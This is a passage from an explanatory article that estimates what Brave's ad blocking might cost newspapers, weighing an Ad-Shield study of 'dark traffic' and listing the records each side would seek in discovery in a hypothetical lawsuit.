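These estimates could easily be too high. Many people read the Times in its own apps, where Brave's browser doesn't block ads, and some Brave users would have blocked the ads anyway. Brave users may also be more or less likely than other people to read the Times. The numbers of ads per page and pages per reader are still invented. The invented example may still understate the newspapers' losses.

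### A study of what ad blocking costs publishers

In August 2025, Ad-Shield, which sells ad-recovery tools to publishers, published an analysis of more than 5 billion page views. It estimated the extent of "dark traffic", the company's term for visits in which software blocks both the ads and the scripts that count visitors. According to PPC Land, Ad-Shield estimated that nearly 976 million people generated such traffic in 2025 and that it made up 79% of ad blocking. Dustin Cha, Ad-Shield's co-chief executive, put the cost at 18% of revenue across the open web.

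Brave had about 101 million users at the time, roughly a tenth of Ad-Shield's total. If every person who blocks ads costs publishers the same amount, Brave's users would cost them about 2% of their revenue. A newspaper that could earn $100 million a year from web advertising would lose about $2 million of it because of Brave.

That estimate deserves little weight. Ad-Shield benefits when publishers believe that ad blocking is expensive, and Brave's default setting lets through some ads that a blocker in the "dark" category would stop. The loss per person must also vary widely between websites. Advertisers with fixed budgets may respond to blocking by showing more ads to readers who don't block them, so a publisher can recover some of the missing income. The study doesn't show how many people would stop blocking ads if Brave disappeared, or how much Brave earned because of its blocking.

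The newspapers could get better evidence by asking a random sample of their Brave readers to turn off Shields and comparing the income from that group with the income from other Brave readers. They would need to count people who refused and left, since lost visits would offset some of the gain. The experiment would measure what the newspapers could earn if Brave readers saw their ads, but it wouldn't show what those readers would do without Brave.

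### The records each side would need

In discovery, the newspapers would need several kinds of record from Brave:

- monthly ad revenue by product and country, with search ads shown in other browsers listed separately
- the cost of running the ad business, payments to Rewards members, and any transfers to the Cayman Islands company that operates Rewards
- surveys and tests that show why people install Brave, and whether they would stay if it stopped blocking ads
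- sales presentations and price lists that show whether advertisers pay more to reach people who see few other ads

Brave would ask the newspapers for their ad rates, how much ad space goes unsold, and anything they know about readers who block ads. It would also ask for their server logs, which record requests for articles even when Brave blocks the scripts that count visits. The newspapers would still have to distinguish Brave from other browsers in those logs.

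The hardest figure to obtain would be the share of Brave users' browsing that takes place on the newspapers' pages. Brave says it doesn't receive its users' browsing histories. Schmetz said in the interview reported by PPC Land that Brave doesn't even have access to the record of whether someone clicked a search ad and later bought something. A court can't make Brave hand over records it has never had, so the newspapers would probably have to recruit a panel of Brave users who agree to share what they read. They could argue that Brave should not benefit from records being missing because of its own design, but *Michel Cosmetics* puts the burden of proving lost sales on the plaintiff.
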